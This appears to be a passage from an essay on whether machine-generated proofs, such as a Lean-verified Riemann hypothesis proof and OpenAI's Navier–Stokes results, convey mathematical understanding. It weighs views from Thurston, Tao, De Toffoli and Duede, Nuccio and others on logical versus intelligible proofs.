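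They also propose a practical test in which an AI company chooses one important theorem and sends somebody to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The speaker would have to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer unexpected questions. This would be a good test of the speaker's understanding, because such questions are likely to involve new cases and missing assumptions. It wouldn't test the theorem's truth as thoroughly as Lean does, and a brilliant speaker could succeed with a proof that contains a subtle gap.

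### Answers and solutions

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede also want proofs that people can understand, but they give formal checking a larger role. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, explain to other experts and use. The two usually went together in the past, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first seeing why the theorem was true.

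They wrote this about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which in their terms gave mathematicians an answer but perhaps not a solution, since a solution has to be both logical and intelligible. They are equally critical of arguments that convey a grand idea but fail to establish the theorem. Their example is Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces, which left out so much detail that critics saw it as an obstacle to other researchers.

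In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply the same standard to Alpöge's release. They argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible to justify belief in the way mathematicians expect. Mathematicians trust one another's results, but a proof lets a reader, in principle, check the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

Nobody could do this by reading Alpöge's code. Avigad and colleagues estimate that an expert can review a few thousand lines of Lean in a week. At 3,000 lines a week, the code's 17 million lines would take more than a century. But a sceptic can run several kernels on the code, and then has to trust the software and hardware but not Alpöge. Human proofs can also be too long for one reader. The classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and few people could check them all alone.

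So their point about belief is weaker than their point about ideas. Someone who has run the checks has a very good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but may have learned nothing from them about why it is true.

### Understanding as the aim

Thurston's essay is the usual source for the view that mathematicians exist to produce understanding. He proposed replacing the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" His best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof relied on a huge computer calculation and was controversial. Thurston thought people objected because they wanted to understand the proof, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

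Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics that lacked full proofs and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget this context. Without it, he sounds like an early critic of AI proofs.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn argued that mathematicians must be honest about what their published work proves and that the goal is a proof in the written record. They quoted Thurston's remark that experts quickly believed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts' understanding was valuable, but it didn't reveal the gap that referees found in 1993.

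In the lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) explains why mathematicians could neglect this difference for so long. He describes traditional mathematics, or "Math 1.0", as a system built for a time when proofs were scarce. Solving an open problem usually took expertise, so mathematicians could reward solutions and expect understanding to come with them. Now that AI can produce proofs in large numbers, Tao thinks solutions have become a bad proxy for what mathematicians want, and that pursuing them blindly does harm. In his blog post on the lecture, he describes a "Math 2.0" in which AI tools would help sustain the mathematical community and the understanding that other fields draw on.

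In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his preprints, whose headline theorem stood in for its main innovation, the language that made the theorem possible, especially two definitions. The preprint never reached a journal, but its language became part of a 700-page book. An AI system that proved the theorem another way might not have produced that language, which was the most useful part of the work.

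DeMillo and Lipton think Tao misdescribes the old system, because mathematicians already honour second proofs that explain more. They cite Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proof. But one celebrated case doesn't show that ordinary explanations help people get jobs, which is closer to Tao and Sanderson's concern.

### What an unread proof is good for

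Other mathematicians value the theorem more. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, cares most about concepts and why things are true, but objects to treating every theorem as a proxy for something else. Knowing that a statement is true has value even if the proof is ugly. If an AI system answered a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, Idrissi would welcome the answer, but the work wouldn't feel finished until somebody could explain it.

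Software makes this value easy to see. Many results, including Bui and Heath-Brown's estimate for simple zeros, assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In Lean, such a theorem is a function that takes a proof of the hypothesis as an argument:

```
theorem consequence (h : RiemannHypothesis) : Claim

theorem consequence_now : Claim :=
  consequence riemann_hypothesis
```

`Claim` stands for whatever the paper proved, and `riemann_hypothesis` for Alpöge's theorem. The second theorem no longer has an assumption, and its author doesn't need to know anything about the 17 million lines behind it.

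DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically deletes "if" clauses from the literature, and that an interesting conditional theorem stays interesting whether or not its condition is proved. That may be true of the literature on paper, but in a formal library the change takes one line per theorem. Anyone who wants to apply the result outside mathematics also has good reason to care whether its assumption is true. So "effectively zero" is too low, even for a proof that nobody ever understands.

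It is also normal for mathematicians to rely on proofs they haven't read. Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student that mathematicians can cite papers without reading them in full, as long as people in the field accept the results. If a mathematician wants to know whether an ordinary theorem extends to a slightly different case, someone who knows the proof can usually answer. Nobody can yet do this for the Riemann hypothesis.

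Such experts may appear later. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay critical of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, presents this argument fairly. It cites a report that the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers expected the result to change only the order of events, with people understanding the proof some weeks after it appeared. It also quotes Levent Doğan asking why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay accepts that AI may learn to explain, but argues that mathematicians should withhold acceptance until it does.

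Clearer proofs of Claude's theorem on zeta zeros and of Sendov's conjecture appeared within weeks, but Avigad and colleagues still found the written Navier–Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible after the October release.

The proofs do seem to contain ideas worth extracting. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" but finds "some tremendous ideas" in them. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understand the ideas behind all 372 results, they will find many new uses for those ideas, some practical.

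### Understanding through formalization

Writing formal proofs can produce understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio asks whether anybody could certify that understanding has taken place, and answers that a formalization written by hand is one such certificate.

Authors can seldom copy a textbook argument straight into Lean. They first have to work out how to state the definitions and arrange the proof. The textbook version may be at the wrong level of generality, bury the main idea in calculations, or repeat an argument so often that the common pattern is hard to see. The finished code records how the author solved these problems, and others can inspect it.

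This is a convincing defence of formalization by people, and it contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's picture of formal proofs as dead ends. But it doesn't apply to Alpöge's code, because Nuccio is writing about people who struggle with definitions, and thinks this activity has very little to do with AI. Now that a model can write the file, the file alone no longer shows that its author understood anything. An examiner would have to ask the author why a definition takes the form it does, or what would happen with a weaker hypothesis.

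Nuccio also thinks mathematicians share the blame for neglecting understanding. They decide whom to hire and promote, and have long rewarded publications in prestigious journals far more than time spent working out why something is true.

### What counts as a proof, and what people lose

Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". DeMillo and Lipton write that an unreadable machine-made argument "fails to function as a proof at all", while the Lean and Mathlib communities call Alpöge's code a proof without hesitation. Both sides can agree that the kernels accepted the code and that nobody has explained it. Calling it a logical proof that isn't yet an intelligible one covers both facts.

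Strict definitions of proof can also exclude published work. In November 2025, in the Zulip Chat Archive, Timothy Chow questioned a proposed rule about machine-generated mathematics by pointing to decades of published proofs that rely on computers. Those proofs may no longer count if only formally checked arguments do, and many would also be excluded if humans must be able to understand every step.

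Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether an ordinary proof is a sketch of a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, acknowledge a suggestion that much of that debate is terminological. They argue that a formally correct proof can lack what makes proofs useful to mathematicians, and that a failed attempt can be extremely useful.

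In a 1999 thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, an oracle tells mathematicians whether any statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) gives a small example, Fortnow's results on trade-offs between computing time and memory, which came out of a failed attempt to separate two classes of problems. He might never have made that attempt if he could have asked an oracle.

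Rav's argument needs one update, because he assumed that automated provers couldn't have new ideas, and Sauer's and Calegari's reactions to the October papers suggest that they can. The practical question now is whether people will extract those ideas and keep working on problems that AI has already solved. Tao fears that undigested machine proofs discourage people from looking for better ones.

Researchers could measure some of this by following AI-proved and human-proved theorems of similar importance for several years, counting the later papers that adapt each method separately from those that only cite the theorem. If the AI proofs' methods were adapted less often at first but later caught up, understanding would only have been delayed, whereas a lasting gap would mean that some of it had been lost. Researchers could also give specialists the four tests after six months and again after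 two years, using cases that no published explanation covers.

OpenAI's October release could be used to test Tao's fear that a machine solution drives people away from a problem. If it does, new work on the 372 solved problems should fall relative to work on those the model was given but did not solve. The solved problems were probably easier or closer to known methods, so a fair study would also have to compare how active each group was before October.

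Calegari doubts that solving problems can exhaust a subject. He writes that even if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, thinking this had "solved number theory" would be like thinking the periodic table solved chemistry.

If AI systems learn to reuse one another's proofs without human help, measurements can't settle how much human understanding is worth. Aaronson wants to keep people at the centre, and observes that the alternative is to let AI do the understanding as well. Someone who mainly wants reliable theorems for engineering might accept that alternative. It would defeat the purpose for Thurston, who judged mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly.
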